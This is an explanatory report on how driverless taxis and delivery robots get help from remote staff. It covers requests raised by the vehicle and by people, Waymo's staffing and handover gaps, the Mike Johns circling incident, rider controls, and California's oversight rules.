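# Help requests raised by riders, bystanders and first responders for driverless cars and delivery robots

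## How a driverless car gets help from people

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself. Passengers order one through a phone app, and an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that replace the human driver, steers, brakes and responds to traffic. The best-known American service is Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project and is still part of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo operates in 15 US metropolitan areas (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*). Tesla has run a service in Austin, Texas, since June 2025, and Zoox, which Amazon owns, also runs a robotaxi service. Sidewalk delivery robots, small wheeled machines that carry meals and parcels at walking pace, raise some of the same problems.

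All of these services rely on remote staff, who respond to requests from the cars, talk with passengers and take calls from the police, and on field staff, who drive out to fetch cars that cannot move. Some of this help begins with a vehicle-raised request, which the car's system sends. The rest begins with a human-raised request, in which a rider, a bystander or a first responder (a police officer, firefighter, paramedic or emergency dispatcher) notices trouble and contacts the company.

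### Why a driverless car stops

Engineers design an automated driving system for a limited set of roads, speeds and weather. These limits have widened over time. When Waymo (2018) applied to the California Department of Motor Vehicles for permission to test cars with nobody at the wheel, it ruled out heavy rain, flooded roads and snow. Its newer guide for the emergency services allows driving in all rain and lists only widespread snow or ice as a limiting condition. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles in Public Road* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers and practitioners agree that current systems cannot handle every situation a human driver can, and describes remote staff as a way to bridge that gap.

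When the ADS cannot safely continue, it puts the car into a minimal risk condition, meaning stopped or pulled over. Waymo's 2018 application defined this as a low-risk mode in which the car reaches a reasonably safe state, such as a complete stop, after a failure leaves the ADS unable to do all of the driving. A change in conditions, such as weather worsening beyond the system's limits, can trigger the same response. The software runs thousands of checks for faults every second. How the car stops depends on the type of road, the traffic and the extent of the failure, and no human needs to act.

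A "reasonably safe" stopping place can still be in a traffic lane. Waymo warns riders on a help page that the car may pull over or, if necessary, stop in the road. Stopping in a lane keeps a faulty car from driving badly, but it can also block a fire engine.

A car may also stop for less serious reasons while it waits for advice. In early 2026, several companies described how their remote staff support vehicles, in response to questions from Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts. When a car run by Motional, a robotaxi developer, meets unusual traffic controls at a pickup point, it stops and sends remote staff a description of the scene and a proposed plan. If they cannot resolve the problem, the car stays where it is and the company may send someone. Aurora runs driverless trucks, and stopping in the wrong place is more dangerous for them. Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora Responses to Request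 for Information* that a truck should still make a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway, if its request gets no answer.

### A request from the car, step by step

Waymo's reply to Markey, dated February 17, 2026 and signed by Ryan McNamara, the company's global head of operations, contains the fullest account of a help request raised by a vehicle. If cones and a parked truck leave no obvious way through a street, for example, the automated driving system (ADS) classifies the scene as ambiguous and sends a request to Remote Assistance, the staff who advise it from a distance. The ADS may send a request even when it could proceed without help, as an extra precaution.

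Software then matches the request with an available agent whom Waymo has trained and certified for that type of request. Simple requests involve checking whether anyone is still in the car or whether the last passenger left a mess, while harder ones involve suggesting a path around an obstacle. A signal takes about 150 milliseconds one way between a car and the American centers, and about 250 milliseconds for centers abroad. The whole exchange takes seconds on average, so most of the delay is the time the agent takes to look and respond.

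The automated driving system keeps driving and working on the problem while it waits for an agent to answer. McNamara wrote that it resolves the "vast majority" of requests before an agent does. The number of requests, which Waymo withholds, would therefore overstate how often an agent's advice gets a car moving.

If advice arrives in time, the ADS checks it against current sensor data, then follows, delays or rejects it. McNamara pointed to a video that Waymo released in 2024, in which an agent suggests a route but the car holds back because a cyclist is about to enter that path. Once the road clears, the car backs up to make space, the agent proposes that it rejoin the road, and it does. The agent then returns to a common pool to wait for the next request, which will probably come from a different car.

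Waymo stresses the word "advice". In *Advice, not control* (2026), a blog post published the same day as the letter, it rejects any comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight for its whole duration. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of automated vehicles, finds this evasive. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026), he argues that all robotaxis in effect have remote drivers, and that the car and its assistant should be judged on whether they are acceptably safe together.

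"Remote drivers" seems too strong for the exchange that McNamara described, since the agent never controls the steering or brakes. Waymo and Tesla do have tools for moving a stopped car remotely at very low speed, but they reserve them for rare cases. Koopman seems right on the larger point. The ADS can reject a path with a cyclist in it, but it sent the request because the scene was ambiguous, so it may have little basis for rejecting plausible but wrong advice. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's program, confirmed that it followed an industry best practice, and examined whether the work counted as assistance or driving. The audit provides useful outside evidence about training and procedure, but weaker evidence about how safe the ADS and remote agents are together.

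### Seventy agents and several thousand cars

McNamara said about 70 Remote Assistance agents are on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars. That is about one agent for every 43 cars. Roughly half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half work in two cities in the Philippines.

Seventy desks staffed around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and Waymo's cars were making more than 400,000 trips a week. Even if agents were never idle, they would have less than two minutes for the average trip. That is too little time to watch whole trips, and McNamara said explicitly that agents do not passively monitor cars to spot when they should step in.

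Waymo's 2018 application listed 52 vehicles and described two teams that would "continuously monitor" the fleet. One of them, Fleet Response, tracked the cars' status in real time. At some point as the fleet grew from 52 cars to 3,000, the company stopped monitoring this way and began waiting for requests. Tesla's operators also work from a queue of requests and cannot connect to a car at will. Zoox told Markey that its remote staff do monitor the fleet, but take no part in a car's decisions until its system sends a request.

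Waymo's fleet has grown since the letter, to 4,000 vehicles in October 2026, with a plan for 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). The interim target is 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). There seems to be no newer public figure for the number of agents. Waymo's news posts up to late October (Waymo, 2026) announced new service areas and a total of 270 million driverless miles, but no staffing numbers. If 70 agents were still on duty, each would now cover about 57 cars. The number on duty may have changed, however, because McNamara expected requests per mile to keep falling and staffing to change accordingly.

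A Waymo agent looks at a car only after being prompted. The car's automated driving system (ADS) can send the prompt, but only if it detects a problem. If it misses one, as when a Waymo in Arizona kept driving in circles with a passenger inside, someone has to call.

### Requests that people start

Waymo planned for calls for help before it had a commercial driverless service. Its April 2018 application included a toll-free hotline for police, firefighters and other first responders, and a help button near the second row of seats. Passengers could also call or send a chat message from the app. The company published its instructions for emergency services that October. Engadget's *Waymo details how emergency services should deal with self-driving incidents* describes a 24-hour number and a "Live Help" button on the ceiling. Police officers could also press the button, according to Government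 Technology's *Police Need Training to Handle AVs Properly, Waymo Says*.

Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025), which covers the company's Jaguar cars, describes a QR code on the front side windows that connects a responder's phone to Waymo's staff. Buttons on the steering wheel connect a call from staff to the car. In Austin in 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting, and Remote Assistance did not clear the road. According to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators*, an officer scanned the QR code, spoke with Waymo's specialists and then drove the car away himself. Switching off automated driving so that a person at the scene can drive is called a manual override.

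Calls of this kind fit poorly into the industry's own terms. SAE International, the engineering body whose standards the field uses, defines remote assistance as advice that a distant human gives a driverless vehicle when its ADS meets a situation it cannot manage. Under that definition, the car's difficulty is what prompts the help. Shi and colleagues note that remote staff may also talk with passengers, but exclude this work because it does not directly affect the vehicle's motion. That is sensible for classifying technology, but it means that a passenger's report of bad driving is formally a customer service matter.

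### Who answers, and how they hand over

Waymo divides the work among several groups. The 2025 guide describes three of them, and the letter to Markey and the company's help pages cover most of the rest.

| Staff group | How a request reaches it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Assistance | The ADS sends it | Answers questions and suggests paths; passes contacts with first responders to the Event Response Team |
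| Event Response Team | First responders call, or Remote Assistance escalates | Talks with police and riders, confirms that the car will stay still, explains how to take manual control, arranges towing |
| Rider support | A passenger uses the car's screen or the app, or the car reports a collision | Talks with passengers through the car's speakers or by phone; sends roadside assistance |
| General support | A bystander or another road user contacts the company | Takes the report |
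| Roadside assistance | Other staff dispatch it | Travels to the car, meets the people there and moves the vehicle |

The Event Response Team is made up of Waymo's most senior remote agents, all based in the United States, and the company counts them among the 70. Waymo does not mention rider support when describing that figure, and it has published no headcount for rider support. Bystanders have the least clear position, because none of the three teams in the guide is responsible for dealing with them.

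A collision involves most of these groups. The car detects the impact and alerts staff. According to the 2025 guide, it brakes to a full stop, but *What to do after a collision*, Waymo's help page for riders and witnesses, says it may first drive to a safer spot. Support staff review the alert, confirm the crash and contact the passenger through the speakers or by phone. They call 911 if the crash warrants it. The Event Response Team deals with the police, collects photographs and sensor logs, and arranges a tow, while roadside assistance goes to the scene. The passenger may have requested help in the same minute, so one crash can produce requests from both the car and a person.

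Public documents are clearest about handovers that begin with the car. According to the 2018 application, Fleet Response notified Rider Support in certain emergencies, and Rider Support then called the passenger. Rider Support agents also received automatic notices of irregular trips and answered the police hotline, a job that has since moved at least partly to the Event Response Team.

The path from rider support to the staff who advise the ADS is harder to trace. A passenger might tell rider support that the car is heading the wrong way around a barrier. Waymo's public documents do not explain how the agent passes that warning to a colleague who can advise the ADS, or how long the transfer takes. The Event Response Team is a likely link, since it deals with both riders and police. Tesla's route appears shorter, because its remote operators handle requests from both the ADS and riders, and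 can speak with riders over two-way audio. Motional separates the two roles more sharply than Waymo or Tesla. Its remote agents see only through the car's exterior cameras and sensors and cannot see or hear the cabin, so a passenger who shouts a warning will not reach them.

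## What it means for a person to notice what the car missed

A passenger's warning has to go through four steps before it changes what a car does, and news reports often don't distinguish between them. The passenger has to notice the problem and report it, and the report has to reach an employee who answers. The staff then have to get the car to act or send someone who can move it.

A rider can notice a problem without reporting it. On July 4, 2026, a man in San Francisco lit a firework in front of a Waymo carrying Rose Peterson, and the car rolled over it as it exploded. Peterson thought the car smelled as if it was on fire. It kept going until it stalled at another intersection, where she and her partner got out and walked. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) mentions no call to Waymo, so Peterson seems not to have reported the problem.

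In May 2026, Elliot Slade and his fiancée were riding along Highway 101 toward San Francisco when their Waymo drove through the cones of a construction zone and sped up in the closed lane, past a truck and workers. Slade pressed the support button, but nobody answered until the car had left the highway on its own. Highway patrol officers also noticed and shouted at the car to stop, which didn't alert the company.

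The response to a problem can fail even when the right people know about it. On the evening of the fireworks, Waymo sent an employee to San Francisco's Emergency Operations Center. Reports of stalled Waymos reached the center more than two hours before the show began. Several of the cars had run out of battery, traffic kept the tow trucks away, and crews took two hours to clear them.

### When a problem counts as missed

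A problem counts as missed here if none of the operator's systems had flagged it when a person first reported it. Those systems are the ADS in the car, the software that manages the trip, and any data-center software that tracks the fleet.

An awkward result of this definition is that a company that leaves a car's request waiting for ten minutes has failed badly but has not missed the problem, because the car flagged it. The flag also has to concern the same problem. A low-battery alert, for example, does not mean that the company knew its car was driving in a closed lane.

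Any count of missed problems understates what the systems overlook, because the definition excludes problems that nobody reports. The count can also include problems that the software would soon have caught. If a rider calls after ten seconds about something the software would have flagged after thirty, the problem still counts as missed. The definition therefore shows only that a person reported the problem first, not that the company would never have found out otherwise.

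### The argument from unwatched cars

Waymo seems to describe a service in which remote assistants do not watch the cars and a car requests help only when its ADS recognizes trouble. Both points need some qualification, and together they do not quite prove that only a person can alert the company to trouble the ADS does not recognize.

#### Does anyone watch?

McNamara denied only that Remote Assistance agents passively monitor the cars. On a help page about roadside assistance, Waymo tells riders, "We monitor all of our active cars." Both statements can be true if other staff or software do the monitoring.

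How much this helps depends on what "monitor" means. An employee watching video from a car would see it drive through cones, but one watching dots on a map would see only that it was moving. A program would catch whatever its engineers wrote it to check for. According to the help page, support will contact riders whose trip stops unexpectedly, and a program could trigger that contact without anyone having watched the car.

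Zoox's remote staff monitor its fleet, so they might notice a problem before the car requests help. But they wait for that request before they get involved, and Zoox's reply to Markey described no way for them to step in earlier. The monitoring is valuable if an employee who sees a car looping can phone the passenger or alert a supervisor before the car requests help. Otherwise it adds little, and Zoox's arrangement is close to Waymo's in practice.

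May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, may be an exception. Nicole DuPuis, who leads its policy work, referred in her reply to the rate at which its remote team "initiates sessions". Taken literally, this means its agents can connect to a vehicle that has not asked for help. But the phrase may just be loosely worded, since the rest of the letter describes agents approving or suggesting driving choices.

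Driverless cars that operate without continuous supervision are also fairly new. An older definition in the California Code of Regulations described a test vehicle as one that needs a test driver or remote operator to "continuously supervise" its driving. Waymo's Remote Assistance agents don't supervise cars this way, and neither do Tesla's operators, who work from a queue. This has not been shown to be true of everyone at either company.

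#### Do cars ask only when they recognize trouble?

This premise is slightly too strong, because Waymo's ADS sometimes asks for help only as an extra precaution. Some alerts also require no judgment about ambiguity. For example, Waymo designed its collision alerts to reach staff in about 100 milliseconds.

Still, the car requests help only if its software classifies the situation as one that warrants a request. *Detecting that an autonomous vehicle is in a stuck condition* (Herbach and Fairfield, 2015), an early Google patent, describes a narrow rule for this. If the car's speed is at or below a threshold and it has detected no traffic signal or sign that would explain the delay, it identifies a cause, such as a parked vehicle in its path, and starts a timer whose length depends on that cause. If the cause is still holding the car up when the timer runs out, the car sends a request for assistance.

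The patent sets the threshold between zero and three meters per second, or just under 7 miles per hour. A car circling a parking lot at a steady 10 miles per hour would never start the timer. Waymo's current software presumably has many other triggers, so the patent doesn't show what its cars do now. But it shows how a sensible rule for detecting a stuck car can miss one that keeps moving without making progress.

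Koopman told the New York Times, in an article that The Star republished, that driverless cars often do not recognize that they are in trouble and that the technology is "prone to overconfidence" in novel situations. Waymo spokesperson Sandy Karp replied that the rate of unusual incidents was falling as the company expanded.

A falling rate of help requests would not settle this dispute. According to Motional's reply to Markey, about 90% of the company's remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles. The share is now about 6%, which the company plausibly attributes to better lane changes and avoidance. But requests would also fall if the software's confidence rose without any improvement in its driving. Distinguishing between these explanations would require data on how often cars got into trouble without requesting help.

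A Waymo carrying a passenger named Slade first tried to merge into other lanes, according to ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026), so its software had probably detected a problem with its own lane. It still drove into the closed section of the construction zone. Records filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, listed seven cases on Bay Area roads in a single day, and Waymo recalled the software on almost 4,000 cars.

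Waymo recalled its software again on November 20, 2026, over closed freeway lanes and intersections where people direct traffic by hand, as Hogan reported in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. California had banned Waymo's cars from freeways earlier that month. In one of the incidents behind the ban, a Waymo tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock.

These cars plainly made the wrong driving decisions. It is harder to establish whether they also failed to request help, because Waymo's ADS keeps driving while it waits for an answer. At 65 miles per hour, a car covers nearly 500 feet in five seconds, so Slade's car could have sent a request at the first cone and passed the workers before an agent had finished looking at the scene. Passengers can't tell whether a car sent a request and kept driving or never sent one. Koopman's claim seems likely to be right for many of these incidents,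 but passengers' accounts cannot confirm it for any particular ride.

#### Alerts from outside the driving system

Even if no assistant is watching and the ADS has recognized nothing, other software could still alert the company. The automatic notices of irregular trips in Waymo's 2018 application were an early example.

Staff can learn of problems unrelated to driving, such as a passenger who has fallen asleep. Carlson and Lung (2026), in *Robotaxi Riders Are Falling Asleep, Sparking Frantic 911 Calls*, described how Ditto Kasendar fell asleep on a six-minute Waymo ride in Los Angeles. A remote assistant spoke to him repeatedly through the car's speakers and called 911 when he did not wake. Firefighters woke him nearly an hour after the trip ended. In Austin, emergency services recorded 99 calls about sleeping riders in Waymo's first nine months there.

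Nobody in or near Kasendar's car seems to have reported anything, and the ADS faced no difficult or ambiguous road scene. A timer may have flagged that the trip had not closed properly, or the car may have sent a request for an agent to check whether anyone was still inside. Either way, the company learned of the problem without a human report.

A similar check could catch a car driving in circles, using only the car's position, its destination and a clock. If the distance left to travel stops falling and the arrival time keeps getting later, something is wrong, even if the cameras show nothing unusual. Slade's ride would probably have passed this check because his car was heading the right way at highway speed, and its arrival estimate may have looked good.

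A weaker version of the argument therefore still holds, in which people are the only source of help when the ADS misreads a situation and no other program checking the trip detects a problem. This version covers fewer cases than the original conclusion, but they may include some of the most dangerous, since a car can make good progress while driving where it should not.

### Mike Johns's ride

The best-known story of a driverless car failing to detect its own problem is a poor example of such a failure. On December 9, 2024, Mike Johns, an artificial intelligence consultant from the Los Angeles area, was taking a Waymo from Scottsdale, Arizona, to Phoenix's airport when the car began circling in a parking lot. Johns filmed part of it and posted the video on LinkedIn, where he wrote that the car had made eight circles.

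The Los Angeles Times' *Los Angeles man is trapped in circling Waymo on way to airport* (2025) reports that the video showed Johns calling customer service to report the circling. If so, this could be a clear case of a problem that the car missed, the passenger noticed, and the company learned about from him.

Most of the other evidence, however, suggests that Waymo noticed the problem and contacted Johns first. FOX LA's *Waymo passenger almost misses flight after car drives in circles* quotes the agent in the video telling Johns that she "received notification" of a possible routing issue. Lake's Fortune article, *A Waymo passenger filmed his self-driving cab losing control* (2025), says the agent began speaking over the car's speakers "all of a sudden". Johns himself told CNN that he had not contacted support, and that Waymo had recognized the issue and contacted him, according to Bacon's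 *Waymo passenger nearly misses his flight after car drives in circles*. His account carries some weight because he was angry with the company and had no obvious reason to give it undeserved credit.

So something had very probably alerted Waymo before Johns spoke to anyone, but it is unclear what. The ADS may have sent a request, or trip software may have detected that the car was making no progress. The word "notification" suggests an automatic message, but a phone call from someone in the parking lot could also have led to a notification.

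#### Why the car kept circling

The agent told Johns that she could not control the car but was trying to get it to pull over, and she asked him to open the Waymo app. Two screens in the car showed that it was pausing the ride and "finding a spot", but it kept circling. Johns later complained to Lake that the problem was "between you and the car, not my phone".

The instruction to pull over may have kept the car circling for a while, if the car first had to find a suitable place to stop. Waymo attributed the episode to a software fault, which it told reporters it had since fixed. The fault would explain why the circling began, but not why an employee who knew about it could not end it at once.

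Johns and Waymo nearly agree on how long the delay lasted. Waymo told the Los Angeles Times that it was roughly five minutes, and said just over five in a statement carried by FOX LA. Johns said that solving the problem took five to seven minutes and felt longer. He first posted that he had missed his flight, but later corrected this to say he had almost missed it.

The accounts disagree more about who stopped the car. Waymo credited its rider support team. Perez and Fioresi likewise wrote in *Man nearly misses flight as self-driving Waymo taxi drives around parking lot* that the representative got the car under control after a few minutes. But in ABC13's *Man's ride to airport takes turn after Waymo gets stuck* (2025), Johns says he figured out a fix himself. Both versions could be true if the agent told him what to press in the app and he pressed it.

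Eight circles in five to seven minutes is roughly 40 to 50 seconds each. Johns told Bacon that he was starting to feel dizzy by the fourth loop, and in the video he tells the agent that he is getting dizzy, so the agent probably joined the call two minutes or more after the circling began. Waymo may have been slow to detect the loop, or to connect an agent once it had. For the rest of the delay, an employee who knew about the problem was on the line but could not stop the car.

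On this evidence, the ride looks more like a failure to act than a failure to notice. After an earlier Waymo had trouble with traffic cones, Bryant Walker Smith, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of South Carolina, was surprised that nobody had ordered the car to halt so that roadside assistance could take over. He saw poor coordination among the car, the remote operator and the crew on the ground, as quoted in Stanford CIS's *Traffic cones confused a Waymo self-driving car. Then things got worse*. In both cases the company was already involved and knew of the problem, but the car still did not stop when it should have.

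#### What the logs could settle

McNamara wrote in 2026 that Waymo logs every interaction between an agent and a vehicle. If Waymo also did this in 2024, its logs probably contain the answer. The most important entry is the earliest one about the circling.

| Earliest entry about the circling | Did the operator's systems miss the problem? | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| The ADS sends a request | No | The car asked for help, and the staff were slow to reach it or could not stop it |
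| Trip or fleet software raises an alert | No | The ADS had not recognized the loop, but other software had |
| A bystander contacts Waymo | Yes | The company depended on a person, though not on Johns |
| Johns contacts support | Yes | The Los Angeles Times was right, and Johns's later account was wrong |

Other entries would show how the time was spent. The car's position record would show when the first loop began, and the call record would show when the agent connected. Each command she sent should have a time and a response from the ADS. Comparing the record of what Johns pressed in the app with the time the car left the loop would show whose action ended it.

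California has used a simple version of the most useful field. Its rule on test reports, *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 13 § 227.50*, as it stood in 2025, required companies to report who or what initiated each disengagement, meaning a switch out of automated driving. The choices were the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger. To classify Johns's ride, the list would also have to include bystanders and software outside the car. The rule covered testing in California, so it would not have applied to a paid trip in Arizona.

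### Two invented cases

Suppose a robotaxi stops for a fallen branch on a narrow street at 2:10 p.m. and its ADS sends a request for help, but every remote assistant is busy. At 2:13 the passenger presses the support button, and the employee who answers finds the car's request still waiting. The passenger may have got help sooner by pressing the button, but reported a problem that the company's systems had already flagged. More assistants on duty would have shortened the wait.

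Now suppose the street is closed for a fair, with only a strip of tape across the entrance. The ADS does not recognize the tape as a barrier. At 2:10 the car drives through it and continues slowly between the stalls on its planned route. It sends no request, and because it is on time, the trip software detects no delay. At 2:13 the passenger presses the support button and an employee answers. Until then, nobody at the company knew about the problem. Having twice as many assistants would have made no difference before 2:13, because there was no request to answer. Yet if the company recorded only the button press and the reply, its entries for the two rides would be identical.

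## Requests from riders

A Waymo passenger who wants to get out early can tap "Pull over" on the screen, and the automated driving system will look for somewhere to stop without help from company staff. The passenger can also call rider support from the same screen, but the agent who answers cannot steer the car.

California requires robotaxi companies to describe how they handle riders' requests in a passenger safety plan. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) contains the plan the company submitted in January 2026, which covers most of the ways a rider can make a request.

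| What the rider does | Where | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Taps "Pull over" | Car screen or app | The ADS looks for a safe place to stop |
| Taps "Pull ahead" on arrival | Car screen | The ADS moves the car to the next suitable stopping place |
| Changes the destination | Car screen or app | The ADS drives to the new address |
| Presses the Rider Support button | Car screen | An agent talks with the people in the car over its speakers |
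| Calls or chats | App | An agent answers, typically within 60 seconds |
| Sends an email | App | Staff acknowledge it within 24 hours |
| Taps the 911 option | App | The phone dials the emergency services |
| Responds to a safety prompt | Car screen or app | Staff receive an urgent alert, or the car honks its horn |

### Asking the car to stop

When a rider taps "Pull over", a sound and a message confirm that the car is looking for a safe spot. The ADS chooses one using its detailed map and live sensor data, which can show an open stretch of curb or a cyclist coming up behind. It also accounts for parking laws and the risk of congestion. The rider can cancel the request.

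Waymo's cars choose a stopping place in the same way when a fault forces them into a minimal risk condition. The button therefore lets a rider tell the car to stop, but the software chooses where and when.

Waiting for the car to find a safe spot is fine for a rider who feels carsick. It works less well for a rider who wants to stop because the car is driving badly, since the software that has to find the spot is also the software making the mistake, as in Mike Johns's circling car. None of the controls in the table stops a car immediately. This is sensible, because a passenger who panicked on a freeway could otherwise halt the car in front of a truck, but it also means that a rider who is right about the danger has to wait.

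### Calling a person

Anyone in the car can use the Rider Support button, including friends of the person who booked it. Using the app requires a charged phone, usually the account holder's. According to a Waymo help page, tapping 911 in the app also sends support an urgent notification, and an agent may then call into the car.

Sixty seconds is a good answer time for a question about a lost wallet, but in that time a car travels more than 700 yards at 25 miles per hour and over a mile at 65. Elliot Slade's car had left the freeway before anyone answered his call. A typical time also doesn't show how long the slowest answers take, and those matter most in an emergency. The safety prompt may get a rider to an agent faster, but Waymo's plan gives no separate answer time for urgent requests.

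Agents also have to work out what kind of call they have received. Sarah Vasile, who often rides with Waymo in Los Angeles, used the call button to report that she had stepped in dog mess before getting in. According to TTNews' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*, the staff thanked her and told her the car would return to its depot after her trip. In February 2026, a rider in Austin said that his Waymo kept veering into oncoming traffic and that the support staff he called showed no sense of care or urgency, according to Samuels's *Austin Rider Says Waymo Wouldn’t Stop Veering Into Oncoming Traffic*.

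This is only the rider's account, but an agent who spends most of a shift handling calls about dirty seats and missed drop-offs could plausibly be slow to recognize a rare call about a dangerous car. The agent might also stay calm on purpose, since sounding alarmed could frighten a passenger into opening the door. The rider cannot tell whether a calm agent is getting help or has failed to understand the problem.

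### What a support agent can see and change

Waymo's rider support agents get live information about the trip when they take a call. Waymo may also use cameras in the cabin to help in an emergency or to check that passengers are following the rules. Agents can look through the car's cameras to guide a rider with a disability to the vehicle. They can delay its departure for someone struggling to reach it, and a new tool lets them arrange another Waymo if a trip fails.

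Agents can also end a trip. If an agent learns of possible criminal behavior by a rider, Waymo's policy is to end the trip, have the car pull over at a safe location, and call 911. In July 2026, the company disabled a car and alerted the police because two 15-year-old passengers were allegedly drinking alcohol and shooting toy guns from it (Neuman, 2026, *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns*).

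Waymo's staff can stop a ride against the passengers' wishes, but they may not be able to stop it quickly. Under the policy, the agent ends the trip and the car then pulls over, which suggests that the automated driving system still chooses where. If so, an agent who ends a trip because the car is driving badly gets much the same response as a rider who taps "Pull over".

Advice about the car's path has to come from someone other than rider support, and the safety plan describes part of that handover. Rider support can escalate a problem to the Event Response Team, whose members are trained in remote assistance, dealing with the authorities and supporting riders. A member of that team could in principle listen to a passenger's warning and help the ADS act on it.

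The plan does not specify when, or how fast, a complaint about driving should go to the Event Response Team. Its general description of escalation is about customer service. Agents try to resolve a concern during the initial contact, with help from an escalation lead, and pass anything that needs further investigation to a team from several departments. That procedure suits a disputed charge but would be far too slow for a car on the wrong side of the road. Hopefully, Waymo's internal instructions contain something more direct.

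### How Tesla and Zoox differ

Tesla's remote operators answer requests from riders, over two-way audio, and from the automated driving system (ADS). According to Tesla's reply to Markey, they can also change the destination or a point along the route, lock or unlock the doors, restart the car's systems, and move the car a short distance forward or back.

Tesla seems to have an advantage over Waymo here, because a passenger who reports a blocked street may already be speaking to someone who can reroute the car, with no handover. However, Tesla's letter describes advice and changes of path under requests from the ADS, and only conversation under requests from riders. The list of commands follows both descriptions, so operators can probably use them for either kind of request, but Tesla does not say so explicitly.

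Tesla's operators could not take control of a car that was veering at speed. They can drive a car directly only as a last resort and only when it is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and the software then limits them to 10 miles per hour. For a moving car, the most useful command on the list is probably a new destination, but this still relies on the ADS to drive there properly. Tesla's letter also did not answer Markey's question about how long requests wait for a person.

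Zoox puts an emergency call button above its passengers and offers the same function on the screen and in the app. According to TTNews, the button connects passengers to a support representative, who contacts emergency services if necessary. Separate staff, whom Zoox calls TeleGuidance tacticians, advise the driving system. In its reply to Markey, Zoox said they have no access to riders' personal information.

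Keeping tacticians away from personal data protects riders' privacy. A representative could still pass on a warning such as "the car is heading into a closed street", which contains nothing personal. But Zoox's letter describes tacticians as responding to the ADS and does not mention requests from support staff. Zoox therefore seems to have the same gap as Waymo between the person who hears the passenger and the person who can advise the car.

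### When the company calls first

Support staff sometimes act before a rider asks for help. At Waymo, they may speak to riders if the car's sensors detect an unfastened seat belt, and they receive an alert if someone interferes with the car's exterior sensors. They also contact riders when the onboard software detects that something has interrupted the trip.

After a blackout in San Francisco left Waymo cars stuck in the streets, California's Public Utilities Commission asked how passengers in stopped cars could get out and whom they could contact. Waymo (2026) replied on January 30 that it tells riders to stay seated and belted if the car cannot proceed, but that they may use their own judgment and leave. Riders get these instructions from the app, a safety video, the screen and support agents.

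Whether riders stay in a stopped car or get out hardly matters on a quiet side street, but on a fast road, staying may be dangerous and getting out may be worse. Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo driverless cars in Austin slammed with complaints* describes a video from riders who said they were stuck in a stalled Waymo beside Lake Austin Boulevard while traffic sped around them. Waymo replied that riders can always pause the trip and get out by pulling the door handle.

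The reply addresses the claim that the riders were trapped, but doesn't help them decide whether to open the door. A support agent with access to the car's outside cameras could tell them when there was a gap in the traffic, and Waymo's cars can warn a passenger who opens a door as a cyclist or scooter approaches. But riders left to decide for themselves may never have been in a driverless car before, and probably don't know how long the car will stay where it is.

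### California's rules

The state's Department of Motor Vehicles licenses the cars, and its Public Utilities Commission licenses the business of carrying passengers in them. The department's 2018 rules for driverless testing required a two-way link so that remote staff and passengers could talk if a failure put people in danger. The commission regulates mainly through the passenger safety plan.

A company that wants to change its service in a way that materially affects the plan has to submit a new version. It files a Tier 2 advice letter with the commission, which takes effect only when the commission's staff approve it in writing. Anyone may protest within 20 days. Waymo's previous update dates from March 2025, and the staff approved it that May. The company needed another in January 2026 because it was expanding to places such as San Diego and Sacramento and introducing a new car, the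 Ojai. The new version also added the urgent support prompt and the button that lets riders honk the horn.

This arrangement gives the public a useful description of what riders can do, but it is weaker as a guarantee. Waymo's figure of 60 seconds describes how fast it usually answers, so a five-minute wait would not clearly break a promise. A maximum wait for urgent calls, or a published figure for the slowest 1% of them, would be easier to enforce.

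The plan also mentions a record that could show how often riders report bad driving. Every contact with rider support creates a case, which Waymo sorts by type of issue and keeps under the commission's rules. The plan's examples are account setup, requests for service in new areas, extra time at pickup and questions about promotions, none of which concerns how the car drives. Waymo presumably has a category for driving complaints too, since it tracks less serious matters such as promotions. If those cases included the time and whether the car had already sent a request, they would give a good indication of how many problems riders notice before the car does.

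### How passengers decide to call

A passenger in a driverless car can't ask a driver what is going on, so they have to judge whether a strange maneuver is a mistake or just unfamiliar driving, and then whether it is worth calling for help. There seem to be few experiments on this decision, and much of the research concerns shared shuttles, not robotaxis.

Loughborough University's *How passengers respond to self-driving taxi emergencies* comes closest to the robotaxi case. It describes a chain of decisions in which passengers recognize a danger, assess the risk, communicate with the system and recover afterward. The university's researchers test such emergencies in virtual reality, which is sensible because it would be unethical to put volunteers in a car that drives toward oncoming traffic. Still, people who know they are in a simulation may be calmer, or quicker to try the buttons, than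 they would be on a real road.

Passengers might be slower to act when others are aboard, if each assumes that someone else will press the button. *The Significance of the Bystander Effect on Personal Responsibility in Critical Situations* (2024) tested this in shared automated vehicles. Participants went through critical situations either alone or with other passengers, and their behavior did not differ significantly between the two conditions. This is mildly encouraging, but it does not rule out a small effect, and strangers on a late-night shuttle may behave differently from participants who know they are being studied.

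People may also want different ways to call for help in different emergencies. In *Expectations of Emergency Communication Systems in Autonomous Bus Shuttles*, a survey by Mayas and colleagues, respondents most often preferred an audio call to a control center for a fire or a medical emergency. Support for an SOS button was highest for a robbery, probably because a passenger can press one without attracting attention.

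These are stated preferences, and someone facing a robber might act differently. But the answer about robbery suggests a weakness in Waymo's design. When a passenger presses the app's 911 button and an agent responds through the car's speakers, everyone in the cabin learns that somebody has called for help. A text chat would be more discreet, if the passenger could type.

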